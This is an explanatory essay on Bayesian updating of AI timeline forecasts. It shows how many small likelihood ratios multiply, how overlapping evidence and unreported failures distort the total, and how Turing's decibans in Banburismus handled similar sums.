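# Whether many individually weak AI developments can add up to a large timeline update

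## Odds, likelihood ratios and AI timeline forecasts

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Forecasters express it in probabilities and revise it in response to news such as a new model, a benchmark score, a company's revenue or a failed product. Most such items are only slightly more likely if powerful AI is near than if it is far off, so each justifies only a small change to the forecast.

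Suppose a forecaster looks at thirty AI releases over a year, correctly judges each one minor, and in December leaves the forecast where it stood in January. Whether the forecast should have changed depends on how the thirty small effects combine. Under probability theory they multiply, but only to the extent that each release brings information that the others did not.

### What a timeline forecast contains

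A full forecast covers a range of dates. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes regular forecasts, estimates when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that the leading company would keep even if it had to dismiss all its human software engineers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gives the dates by which Kokotajlo and Lifland each thought this 10%, 50% and 90% likely. Kokotajlo's were January 2027, November 2027 and April 2030. Lifland's were June 2027, January 2030 and October 2070. Although the two work from the same model, their 90% dates are about forty years apart, compared with five months for their 10% dates.

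A development can also be strong evidence about one milestone and almost none about another. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, says that software engineering is only one part of AI research and development, and a shrinking share of the staff's time as AI takes it over. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt sets a demanding standard for full automation, which is met when firing every human would slow the work by only about 5%.

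The arithmetic is easiest with two hypotheses, so the running example uses two. The short hypothesis is that AI will be able to fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2030, and the long hypothesis is that it will not. The forecaster starts with a probability of 20% for the short hypothesis and 80% for the long one.

The 20% is an illustrative figure that makes the sums easy, and several published forecasts are well above it. Greenblatt's early 2026 forecast gave about a 26% chance of full automation by the end of 2028, two years before the deadline in the example. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has a later central date and describes its parameters as mostly educated guesses. Readers can use the same method with a different starting number.

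### Odds and Bayes' rule

The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability of its rival. Probabilities of 20% and 80% give odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability again, in this case 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.20.

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a development favours one hypothesis over the other. It is the probability of the development under the short hypothesis divided by its probability under the long one. Suppose a leading lab is about to release a new flagship model. The forecaster thinks the model is 88% likely to clearly beat its predecessor at coding if the short hypothesis is true, and 80% likely to do so if the long one is. The likelihood ratio for that result is 0.88 / 0.80 = 1.1.

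Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, takes a simple form in odds:

new odds = likelihood ratio × old odds

In *Bayes Factors*, a widely used review for statisticians, Kass and Raftery (1995) state the same rule using the term "Bayes factor", which is the likelihood ratio in a simple two-way comparison like this one. They stress that the factor does not depend on the old odds. Two forecasters who start at 5% and 60% can therefore agree on the factor by which a release should multiply their odds.

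When the model arrives and does beat its predecessor, the update runs as follows:

0.25 × 1.1 = 0.275

0.275 / 1.275 ≈ 0.216

The forecast moves from 20% to about 21.6%. Many people would not bother to write that down.

Only the likelihood ratio enters the sum. The model's success was very likely under both hypotheses, so it moved the forecast little, however good the model was. Wiblin applies the same reasoning to METR's time horizon chart, one of the best known in the field. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. By mid-2026 it was doubling about every four months. Wiblin found this impressive but had expected it, so did not count it as a reason to change the forecast.

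### Weak evidence, large updates and the weight of evidence

Here, a development is weak evidence if its likelihood ratio is roughly between 0.8 and 1.25, and an update is large if it multiplies or divides the odds by three or more. For example, tripling the odds raises a probability of 20% to 43%.

Taking logarithms makes a long list of likelihood ratios easier to combine, because they can be added instead of multiplied. The logarithm of a likelihood ratio is called the weight of evidence, and its best-known early use was in wartime codebreaking. *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (Good, 1979) describes how Alan Turing, whose statistical assistant Good had been in 1941, measured it in "bans" and "decibans". A deciban is a tenth of a ban, so the weight in decibans is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. The ban was named after the town of Banbury, where the codebreakers'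 scoring sheets were printed. *Did Alan Turing Invent the Bayes factor?*, from Bayesian Spectacles, traces likelihood ratios back to Johann Lambert in 1760 and the phrase "weight of evidence" to the philosopher C. S. Peirce in 1878.

Here is what various ratios do to a forecast of 20%:

| Likelihood ratio | Weight (decibans) | New odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | −4.8 | 1 to 12 | 7.7% |
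| 0.8 | −1.0 | 1 to 5 | 16.7% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 1.1 | 0.4 | 1.1 to 4 | 21.6% |
| 1.25 | 1.0 | 1.25 to 4 | 23.8% |
| 3 | 4.8 | 3 to 4 | 43% |

Percentage points are a poor measure of evidence. Good's survey *Weight of Evidence* compares a rise from 1/2 to 3/4 with a rise from 3/4 to 1. Both are 25 points, but the first takes a likelihood ratio of three, and no finite ratio is enough for the second. Small updates are distorted in the same way. A ratio of 1.1 raises a forecast of 50% by more than two points and a forecast of 2% by a fifth of a point, though the evidence is equally strong.

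Good also held that a deciban, or perhaps half of one, is about the smallest weight of evidence that human judgement can perceive. One deciban is a ratio of about 5/4, which is why the boundary for weak evidence is set there. His claim rests more on an analogy with the decibel in hearing than on measurement, but if it is roughly right, it helps explain why the forecaster in the puzzle feels no change of opinion. A release with a ratio of 1.1 weighs only 0.4 decibans, which is too little to notice. The codebreakers got around this problem by writing their scores down and adding them up.

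A large update can also come from a single development. In November 2026 METR reported that capabilities at the AI company Anthropic had improved about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, called the report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. It also surprised Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who read it as showing that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance. After the report, they forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. A report like this is hard to miss, while thirty releases spread over a year are much easier to overlook.

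### Conditional independence

Likelihood ratios multiply directly only when the developments are conditionally independent, meaning that if we knew which hypothesis was true, learning of one development would not change the probability of another.

Queen Mary University of London's teaching page *Independence and conditional independence* gives the example of two colleagues, Norman and Martin, who are sometimes late for work. A train strike makes both more likely to be late, even if only one of them takes the train, because it puts more traffic on the roads. Someone who sees Norman come in late should therefore raise their probability that Martin will be late too, unless they already know about the strike, in which case they learn nothing more about Martin from Norman's lateness.

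In the AI example, the hypothesis takes the place of the strike. If two releases are connected only through which hypothesis is true, short or long, the forecaster may multiply their ratios. Now suppose that Norman and Martin share a car. Then, even if we already know about the strike, one man's lateness is strong evidence that the other is late too. AI developments often have a shared cause like this, such as one model behind two benchmark records, one lab behind several announcements, or the general pace of progress. For such a pair, the forecaster has to calculate the second ratio given that the first development has happened, and it will often be much closer to one.

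### Conservation of expected evidence

A forecaster's probability today must also equal the average of the probabilities they might hold after future releases, each weighted by how likely it is. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, gave this rule its name and derives it in three lines from the definition of conditional probability.

The flagship model shows it at work. Before the release, the forecaster's overall probability that the model will clearly beat its predecessor is 0.2 × 0.88 + 0.8 × 0.80 = 0.816. If it does, the forecast rises to 21.6%. If it does not, the likelihood ratio is 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6, and the forecast falls to 13.0%. The average is

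0.816 × 21.6% + 0.184 × 13.0% ≈ 20%

which is where the forecast began. A probable small rise balances an improbable larger fall.

So a forecaster can reasonably predict the direction of the next update, as the one in the example does by giving a rise a probability of about 82%, but it is a mistake to expect a rise on average. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, makes this distinction about the probability of a catastrophe from AI, after watching people grow more worried each time a better model came out, even when they could have predicted the improvement. Carlsmith also concludes that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that a probability they hold will later double. A forecaster at 20% who is fairly sure of being at 40% next year should raise the estimate now.

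A failure of the flagship model would have had a likelihood ratio of 0.6, further from one than anything that counts as weak evidence. A forecaster who counts the thirty small successes but not the delays and disappointments therefore leaves out the stronger evidence.

### Two opposed worries

People who dismiss developments one at a time may miss their combined weight and underreact, changing their forecast less than the evidence warrants. They ask whether each item is enough to change their mind, decide that it isn't, and then ignore it. *Update Yourself Incrementally* (2007), another of Yudkowsky's essays, argues against treating any observation as either fatal to a theory or worth nothing. It recommends shifting a little in the direction of the evidence and waiting for more.

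Greenblatt's Redwood Research post gives an example of this. Two models from late 2025, Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2, performed well above Greenblatt's expectations. Greenblatt wrote that "This isn't that much of an update by itself", since some models are bound to be large jumps. Then Opus 4.6 also beat expectations, AI systems completed software projects that would take people months or years, and Greenblatt came to expect a large increase in training compute. Greenblatt's probability of full automation by the end of 2028 rose from about 15% to about 26%. This roughly doubled the odds, which is less than a large update but far more than the first surprise seemed to justify.

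Some evidence suggests that underreaction has been more common than overreaction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, the general public, AI experts and Todd had all predicted slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were the main exception. These results are equally consistent with people ignoring small news and with people weighing it properly but starting from too low a probability.

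The opposite worry is that people who count every item will count the same news many times. Treating overlapping evidence as independent is called correlation neglect, and it leads people to update more than the evidence warrants. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and listed four reasons. The forecasters had switched to a new version of METR's time horizon data, added newly tested models to it, and shortened their estimate of the doubling time, partly because of those two changes. Kokotajlo had also lowered a personal estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6, one of the newly tested models, was so impressive. The forecasters sensibly fed all this into a single model. A reader who instead gave each reason its own likelihood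 ratio and multiplied them would count much of the same evidence three or four times.

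## Multiplying many small likelihood ratios

The simplest case is a set of conditionally independent developments, with no overlap to allow for.

NHPR's psychology column *Is Weak Evidence Better Than No Evidence?* gives an example of a single weak ratio. Of every hundred sweets, one bag holds 55 caramels and another holds 45, but somebody has forgotten which bag is which. Drawing a caramel from one of the bags has a likelihood ratio of 55/45, or about 1.22, and raises the probability that it is the first bag from 50% to 55%. If the person draws ten caramels in a row from that bag, returning each sweet before the next draw, the combined ratio is 55/45 to the tenth power, about 7.4, and the probability reaches 88%.

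### Thirty releases

When *n* independent developments all have the same ratio *r*, Bayes' rule becomes

new odds = rⁿ × old odds

For a forecaster who starts at 20%, the results are roughly as follows:

| Ratio of each item | Factor after 10 items | Forecast | Factor after 30 items | Forecast | Items for a factor of 3 | Items for a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 1.2 | 23% | 1.8 | 31% | 56 | 116 |
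| 1.05 | 1.6 | 29% | 4.3 | 52% | 23 | 47 |
| 1.10 | 2.6 | 39% | 17.5 | 81% | 12 | 24 |

A forecaster who sees thirty independent releases, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.10, and ends the year still at 20% has made a serious mistake. If the ratios were really 1.02, the mistake is much smaller, because the forecast should have risen only to 31%.

Likelihood ratios of 1.02 and 1.10 (0.09 and 0.41 decibans) are both too small for anyone to tell apart by feel. But the choice between them determines whether the year's news raises the forecast to 31% or to 81%.

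Consistent errors distort the total more than mixed ones. Suppose the forecaster misjudges each of thirty ratios by about 5%. If some are too high and others too low, most of the errors cancel, and the total is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.3. If every ratio is 5% too high, the total is 4.3 times too high, which would move a forecast from 20% to 52% even if the thirty items carried no information.

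Errors in these estimates may tend to go in one direction. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, based on a controlled experiment and data from betting and financial markets. A forecaster with the same habit would tend to assign a likelihood ratio of 1.05 where 1.02 was right, and to repeat that error for each of thirty developments.

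### Two kinds of evidence with a ratio of 1.1

We can't work out from a ratio of 1.1 for a success alone how much a failure would have counted in the other direction. Two examples show how much this can vary.

Suppose the forecaster gives a particular lab's next model a 0.55 probability of taking first place in some ranking under the short hypothesis, and 0.50 under the long one. First place then has a likelihood ratio of 0.55 / 0.50 = 1.1, and any other result has a ratio of 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9. We will call this a coin-flip release.

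Now suppose the forecaster asks whether a new flagship model will beat its predecessor on a broad set of tests, and gives this a probability of 0.99 if timelines are short and 0.90 if they are long. Success, which we can call an expected success, again has a ratio of 1.1. Failure has a ratio of 0.01 / 0.10 = 0.1, so one failure cancels about 24 successes.

To compare them, we can use the expected weight of evidence. This is the average of the weights that the possible outcomes would carry, with each outcome counted according to its probability. Good reports that Turing calculated it for the codebreakers' method in advance, to judge how much the method would yield. In natural logarithms, if the short hypothesis is true, a coin-flip release has an expected weight of

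0.55 × ln 1.1 + 0.45 × ln 0.9 ≈ 0.0524 − 0.0474 = 0.0050

Thirty of them are expected to add 0.15, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.16. For an expected success the sum is

0.99 × ln 1.1 + 0.01 × ln 0.1 ≈ 0.0944 − 0.0230 = 0.0713

or about fourteen times as much per release.

| | Coin-flip release | Expected success |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success if short is true | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Probability of success if long is true | 0.50 | 0.90 |
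| Ratio for a success | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Ratio for a failure | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Factor matching the expected weight of 30 items, if short is true | 1.16 | 8.5 |
| Items for an expected factor of ten, if short is true | about 460 | about 32 |
| Chance of 30 straight successes if short is true | 1 in 60 million | 74% |
| Chance of 30 straight successes if long is true | 1 in a billion | 4% |

Most real releases probably lie in between. The flagship model in the running example had a 0.88 probability of success under the short hypothesis and 0.80 under the alternative, so a failure would have had a likelihood ratio of 0.6. If the short hypothesis is true, thirty releases like it should bring 26 or 27 successes and three or four failures. Their total expected weight corresponds to a factor of about two.

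#### Checking the ratio for a failure

Turing also noticed that the average likelihood ratio in favour of a false hypothesis is one, which gives a quick check on numbers like these. Good illustrates this with a die that is either fair or loaded to show a six one time in three. A six has a ratio of 2 in favour of loading, and any other number has a ratio of 0.8. If the die is fair, the average is 1/6 × 2 + 5/6 × 0.8 = 1. The AI ratios pass the same check. If the long hypothesis is true, the ratios for coin-flip releases average 0.5 × 1.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1, and those for expected successes average 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.

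A forecaster who gives each success a ratio of 1.1 and each failure a ratio of one fails the test. Suppose the long hypothesis is true and thirty developments that were expected to succeed produce the average result under it, 27 successes and three failures. This forecaster multiplies the odds of the short hypothesis by 1.1 to the power of 27, or about 13. Counting each failure at 0.1 gives the correct factor of about 0.013, which is strong evidence for the long hypothesis.

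#### A long run of successes

If all thirty expected successes occur, the forecaster should multiply the odds by 17.5, even though each success was likely under both hypotheses. The forecaster could have asked in January, as a single question, whether all thirty models would beat their predecessors. The probability of a "yes" was 74% under the short hypothesis and 4.2% under the long one, and 0.74 / 0.042 is about 17.5.

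Wiblin's reasoning about METR's time horizon chart therefore holds only if both hypotheses predicted the trend equally well. If the long hypothesis implied even a 10% chance that the trend would break at each new model, and the short hypothesis implied a 1% chance, then a trend that holds for long enough is strong evidence for the short hypothesis. The size of the update depends on whether people with long timelines expected the trend to break. Many of them may have expected it to continue but doubted that it would lead to full automation, in which case its continuation is only weak evidence against their view.

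Thirty straight wins on coin-flip releases also have a combined ratio of 17.5, but the forecaster should hesitate to rely on it. Even if the short hypothesis is true, the chance of such a run is about one in 60 million. The list is far more likely to be flawed, for instance because whoever drew it up left out the failures.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analysed this effect in *Too good to be true*, using examples from archaeology, legal evidence and the computer tests that cryptographers use to find prime numbers. They found that when there is a small chance of systemic failure, more unanimous evidence can lower confidence in a hypothesis. They also found that even surprisingly low failure rates make high confidence very difficult to reach.

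The same effect occurs with the AI numbers. Suppose the forecaster allows a one-in-a-thousand chance, equal under both hypotheses, that the list leaves out all failures. Eight wins in a row on coin-flip releases multiply the odds of the short hypothesis by about 1.9, raising the forecast to 32%. After that, each win lowers the forecast, because a faulty list becomes more likely relative to luck as the explanation. After twenty wins, the forecast is back at 20%. For thirty expected successes, the same one-in-a-thousand chance reduces the factor multiplying the odds only from about 17.5 to about 17.

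#### How often the total points the wrong way

Even with a complete list and correct ratios, a sum of small weights can mislead. The total of many small independent weights is roughly normally distributed. In *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence* (2003), Good describes Turing's result that the standard deviation of this total, measured in decibans, is about three times the square root of its expected value. Good called this "perhaps the most terrifying theorem in mathematics" because it shows how easily evidence can favour the wrong side.

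For example, if the short hypothesis is true, 460 coin-flip releases have an expected total of ten decibans, with a standard deviation of about 9.5. The total would still favour the long hypothesis about one time in seven. With only thirty coin-flip releases, this would happen more than a third of the time. A forecaster who watches thirty such events and finds a total slightly below zero has therefore learned very little.

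### Decibans and Banburismus

Turing explained the codebreakers' scoring to newcomers in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (2015), a wartime paper that stayed secret until long afterwards. Its example is a man who may have died of heart failure. The starting odds are 1 to 4, as in the AI example, which is a score of −6 decibans. The man died in bed, which adds 4.3. His father died of heart failure, which adds 3.8, and his bedroom was on the ground floor, which adds 10. These three facts add 18.1 in total, bringing the score to 12.1, or odds of about 16 to 1 in favour. Turing said that the facts were "no doubt hopelessly inaccurate", but the codebreakers did the same sum with real messages, and he noted that a calculation could involve thousands of factors.

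Their main target was the German navy's version of the Enigma cipher machine. It used three rotating wheels from a set of eight, which could be arranged in 336 orders. The codebreakers searched for the day's settings with electromechanical machines called bombes. According to *The Secret Life of I. J. Good* (Zabell, 2023), a bombe took about 20 minutes to test one wheel order, so testing all 336 would have taken one bombe about 112 hours. Turing invented Banburismus, a pencil-and-paper method that could often identify the right-hand wheel and so reduce the number of orders to 42.

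#### How the method worked

The codebreakers began with pairs of messages enciphered from nearly the same starting wheel position. If one machine had started four steps behind the other, it went through the same states from its fifth letter onwards as the other had from its first. To find the offset, the codebreakers punched each message as holes in a long sheet, laid one sheet over the other, and slid it along one place at a time. Sale's *The Breaking of German Naval Enigma* does this with two U-boat messages from July 1941. The number of holes that line up stays low until the offset is four, when it jumps to 11, and then drops back to 6 at the next place.

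The jump occurs because some letters are much more common than others in German. At the correct offset, the two enciphered texts have matching letters wherever the two German texts do. Zabell puts the rate of matches at about 1 in 17 for a correct offset and 1 in 26 for a wrong one. With enough correct offsets, the codebreakers could work out the position at which the right-hand wheel had turned its neighbour, which helped them identify the right-hand wheel.

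From those rates, a matching pair of letters has a likelihood ratio of 26/17, or about 1.53, in favour of an offset. A pair that does not match has a ratio of about 0.98, which is very weak evidence against it. At a correct offset, the expected weight of a pair is about 0.0048 in natural logarithms, almost the same as for a coin-flip AI release. The codebreakers would have needed about 475 pairs for an expected factor of ten, but naval messages had at most about 200 letters.

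Counting single letters was therefore not enough. Turing got more evidence from the same messages by scoring runs of matching letters. If a common word appears at the same place in two texts, several letters match in a row, which rarely happens by chance.

#### Why the codebreakers could trust the total

The codebreakers calculated their ratios from the frequencies of letters, and of runs of letters, in large numbers of messages they had already read. A forecaster has no similar record of past worlds in which full automation of AI research did or did not arrive on time, so a ratio of 1.05 for an AI release is a judgement.

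They also knew where their evidence was not independent. In *Paper On Statistics Of Repetitions* (2015), another of the wartime papers, Turing says it would be convenient to assume that a match in one place doesn't affect the chance of a match elsewhere, but that this clearly fails for adjacent letters. The solution was to treat a run of matching letters as one piece of evidence, with a score based on how often runs of that length occurred. Turing assumed independence only for matches separated by a known non-match. AI developments overlap in less regular ways, and the forecaster has to estimate the overlap without a table of frequencies.

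The total score also took non-matches into account. Crypto Cellar Research's *Home Waters Enigma*, an account of the procedure from June 1943, describes how the codebreakers looked up a score using both the number of matches and the length of the overlap between two messages. A longer overlap with the same number of matches scored lower because it contained more non-matches. They reduced the score further if a message might be a dummy, which the Germans sent as a decoy and padded with meaningless strings of consonants. This further reduction allowed for systemic failure, as Gunn and colleagues recommend.

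When Good arrived in 1941, the codebreakers were recording scores to a tenth of a deciban, which kept very small weights from disappearing. Good proposed rounding to whole half-decibans after calculating that this would lose little information, and Zabell says the change halved the time Banburismus took. Rounding can cause larger errors elsewhere. In a guide to Turing's paper, the National Archives works through a simpler cipher in which one letter C scores −5.41 half-decibans. Three Cs score −16 because Turing multiplied before rounding, whereas adding three rounded scores of −5 would give −15. If a forecaster rounded to the nearest deciban, thirty releases, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.10, would add up to zero instead of the correct 12.4 decibans.

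The hypotheses were also much narrower than those in the AI example. Each offset was either right or wrong, and the codebreakers knew how the machine worked. Turing wrote that probability was most useful when the type of cipher was "already fully understood" and only the keys remained to be found. As a contrasting case, he imagined three messages from an unknown cipher that all had the letters V and G in the same two places. He gave a fixed rule that might explain this a starting probability of one in five million, and calculated that the three messages made it a 60 to 1 favourite over chance. He then called the argument partly fallacious because it left out other explanations, such as VG standing for a common pair like TH. An AI forecaster's situation is closer to the unknown cipher than to Banburismus, because the short and long hypotheses each cover many possible futures.

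The codebreakers soon found out whether they were right. In the 1943 account, two pairs of messages each shared a run of four letters and scored 29 and 57 half-decibans. The codebreakers subtracted 27 from each score because any given offset had a prior chance of 1 in 26 of being correct, which left one offset at slightly better than even odds and the other at about 30 to 1. Later the same day they compared two possible reconstructions of how the machine had enciphered part of the starting positions, and the scores made one about 10²⁵ times more probable than the other. They usually sent their results to the bombes around midnight and had the correct setting by four in the morning. If the scoring table had consistently given scores that were too high, failed runs would have revealed it within days. A forecaster adding up AI releases may have to wait until the end of 2030 for a single answer.

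## Drawing up a list that is not one-sided

The codebreakers scored whole messages, so their totals included non-matches as well as matches. Forecasters who get their evidence from the news lack this protection, because AI labs announce successes but seldom announce a failed training run or a product that is six months late. If the list omits the failures, the total will be wrong even if the forecaster chooses each ratio carefully.

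### How much the missing failures matter

Suppose that 100 independent coin-flip releases take place, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 for a good outcome and 0.9 for a bad one. About 55 should turn out well if the short hypothesis is true and about 50 if the long one is. Starting from 20%, the results are:

| Outcomes counted | Factor | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 60 good, 40 bad | 4.5 | 53% |
| 55 good, 45 bad | 1.65 | 29% |
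| 50 good, 50 bad | 0.6 | 13% |
| 60 good, none of the 40 bad | about 300 | 99% |
| 50 good, 25 of the 50 bad | 8.4 | 68% |

The evidence favours the short hypothesis only if at least 53 of the 100 outcomes are good. If 60 are good, the full list justifies a forecast of 53%, but someone who sees only those 60 becomes almost certain of the short hypothesis. The last row is probably closer to real life, because a forecaster who follows the news will hear about some of the failures. Missing half of the failures still turns evidence for the long hypothesis into a large update towards the short one.

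### Solved problems and attempted problems

AI's record in mathematics shows the same difficulty. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, quote a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao: "Successes are announced and failures are not." They call the announced solutions a numerator without a denominator, since nobody outside the labs knows how many problems the AI systems tried. Early in 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* described two researchers' database of attempts on open problems from the work of Paul Erdős, and reported a success rate of one to two percent.

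To avoid a one-sided list, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 open Erdős problems in advance, gave each AI model one attempt at each problem with a budget of $300, and published every result. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four models scored 0%. The following month OpenAI released more than 700 proofs. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, says these proofs solved many of the 68 problems. It lists those solutions separately from its own runs, so the scores remain comparable.

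A proof is valid however many failed attempts came before it. If the question is whether AI can solve a famous problem at all, one success is enough to answer it, and the failures matter only for judging how reliably and cheaply AI can do it. A score of 3% is not automatically evidence for long timelines either, since both hypotheses may have predicted a very low score on such hard problems.

### Fixing the list in advance

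The best protection against a one-sided list is to write down the questions and their deadlines before anyone knows the answers. The questions need to be as detailed as *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* on the prediction market Manifold. The index combines many benchmarks into one number, and the question is about the highest score Epoch AI has reported by 31 December 2026. The rules also cover what happens if Epoch AI changes its method during the year.

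The forecaster should also note in advance what would count against the short hypothesis. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, rose from 55% in late 2024 to 80.9% a year later. The median forecast in a survey at the start of that year was 88%, so progress was slower than those forecasters expected. Someone who saw only the 80.9% in a headline would probably have taken it as a sign of fast progress.

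#### Scoring a silence

When a deadline passes without news, how much the silence counts depends on how likely the lab was to announce a success. For another coin-flip release, if the lab always announces its successes, silence means that it failed, and the ratio is 0.9. If the lab announces only half its successes and none of its failures, silence has a probability of 0.725 under the short hypothesis and 0.75 under the long one, a ratio of 0.97.

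Cotra had to make this kind of judgement about a list of ten tasks published on the blog Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. Cotra scored the list in August, in the blog's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). One of the harder tasks was to organise a wedding for 100 guests. Cotra had not heard of AI organising one and counted the task as not done, because companies had an obvious incentive to offer the service and news of the first such wedding would have spread. Cotra recorded a child's birthday party as unclear, because somebody might have used AI to organise one without telling anyone.

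A missing result can also mean that the models have become too good for the test. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra noted that METR estimated the time horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval that ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model could already do most of the hardest tasks. Cotra doubted that METR could build new hard tasks fast enough to keep measuring through the year. If METR had published no figure in December for that reason, its absence would have favoured the short hypothesis.

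#### When to stop counting

The forecaster should keep counting until the date set at the start. They can check the total along the way, because with correct ratios it fairly summarizes everything counted so far, but they should not stop because the total is pleasing. If the long hypothesis is true, the running total for 100 coin-flip releases will reach a factor of three at some point about one time in eight, but it will be that high at the end only about one time in fifteen. Someone who stops early keeps the large update and never counts the releases that would have reversed it.

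Dropping old questions can have a similar effect. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared events with *AI 2027*, the group's scenario of very fast progress. The scenario had a SWE-bench Verified score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. When the group repeated the comparison in mid-2026, it left out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and estimated that events were moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Retiring predictions whose dates have passed is reasonable, but here it removed a known miss. Deciding in advance when questions expire would avoid any doubt about why they were dropped.

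### How preset forecasts have turned out

AI Digest, a group that surveys people about the coming year in AI, provides a good model for such a list. According to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), its first survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 respondents. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the final results:

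| Question for the end of 2025 | Level given in the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (human baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
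| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters were roughly right about most of the benchmarks, but their forecasts were far too low for revenue and too high for public concern. A list of only the surprises that pointed to faster progress would have included revenue and Cybench but left out SWE-bench and public concern.

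Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave an out-of-date starting figure for OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that the three companies' revenue was running at about $6.4 billion a year at the end of 2024. Many respondents assumed revenue would double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from that starting point.

Setting questions in advance reduces the room for judgement but does not remove it. AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were in four areas. OpenAI changed its rating system in April 2025 and dropped one of the areas, persuasion, so the question about persuasion could not be resolved. AI Digest expected to leave the question on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons unresolved too, but Epoch AI later recorded a "yes" because GPT-5.2 seemed to meet the old standard.

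The date of each forecast matters too. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the model's reported 24% on FrontierMath was above earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025.

Half the respondents expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, but respondents with later dates forecast the benchmarks about equally well. The benchmark results therefore have a likelihood ratio close to one and should barely move the forecaster in the running example, even though the list was fair. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* points out that a naive reading would put the world on track for 2030 because the respondents were about right on benchmarks. The revenue result may be more informative, if people with long timelines had expected lower revenue than people with short ones.

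The survey for 2026 closed on 25 January. Its questions run to the end of December and cover benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. Other forecasts made in advance for the year have mostly proved too slow. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected the longest time horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR reported a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before the Institute's survey had closed. Todd notes that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, and it had reached $100 billion by July.

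The results on Cotra's ten tasks were more mixed. By August AI had matched a ten-year-old at a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem in the International Mathematical Olympiad, both tasks with an 80% forecast. It had not matched a top player at a newer game, made a film fit for a festival or organised the wedding. Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted, but added that the tasks were chosen partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. Fixing a list in advance does not remove bias in how its questions were chosen.

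### Evidence that nobody announces

Some of the best evidence for longer timelines is a jump in ability that did not happen. At the start of 2025, Greenblatt thought that larger training runs and much more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error, might bring very fast progress. That could have meant a time horizon of eight hours at 50% success by August. The larger runs took place, but no very large jump followed. METR's time horizon had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about every 185 days in 2024, so progress had sped up, but by less than Greenblatt had thought quite possible.

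In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt cut the probability of full automation of AI research and development by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, which multiplied the odds by about 0.53. The probability for the start of 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%, a factor of about 0.82. It fell less partly because steady progress made it more plausible that the trend would continue for years, which partly offset the lack of a jump in progress.

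A list compiled from that year's announcements would have included GPT-5 and the new benchmark records, but not the jump that never came. A forecaster who had written "eight-hour time horizon by August" in January could have recorded a miss. Greenblatt raised the 2029 forecast again in early 2026 after new evidence arrived, but this does not mean the earlier cut was a mistake given what was known in August.

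### A selection effect that hides progress

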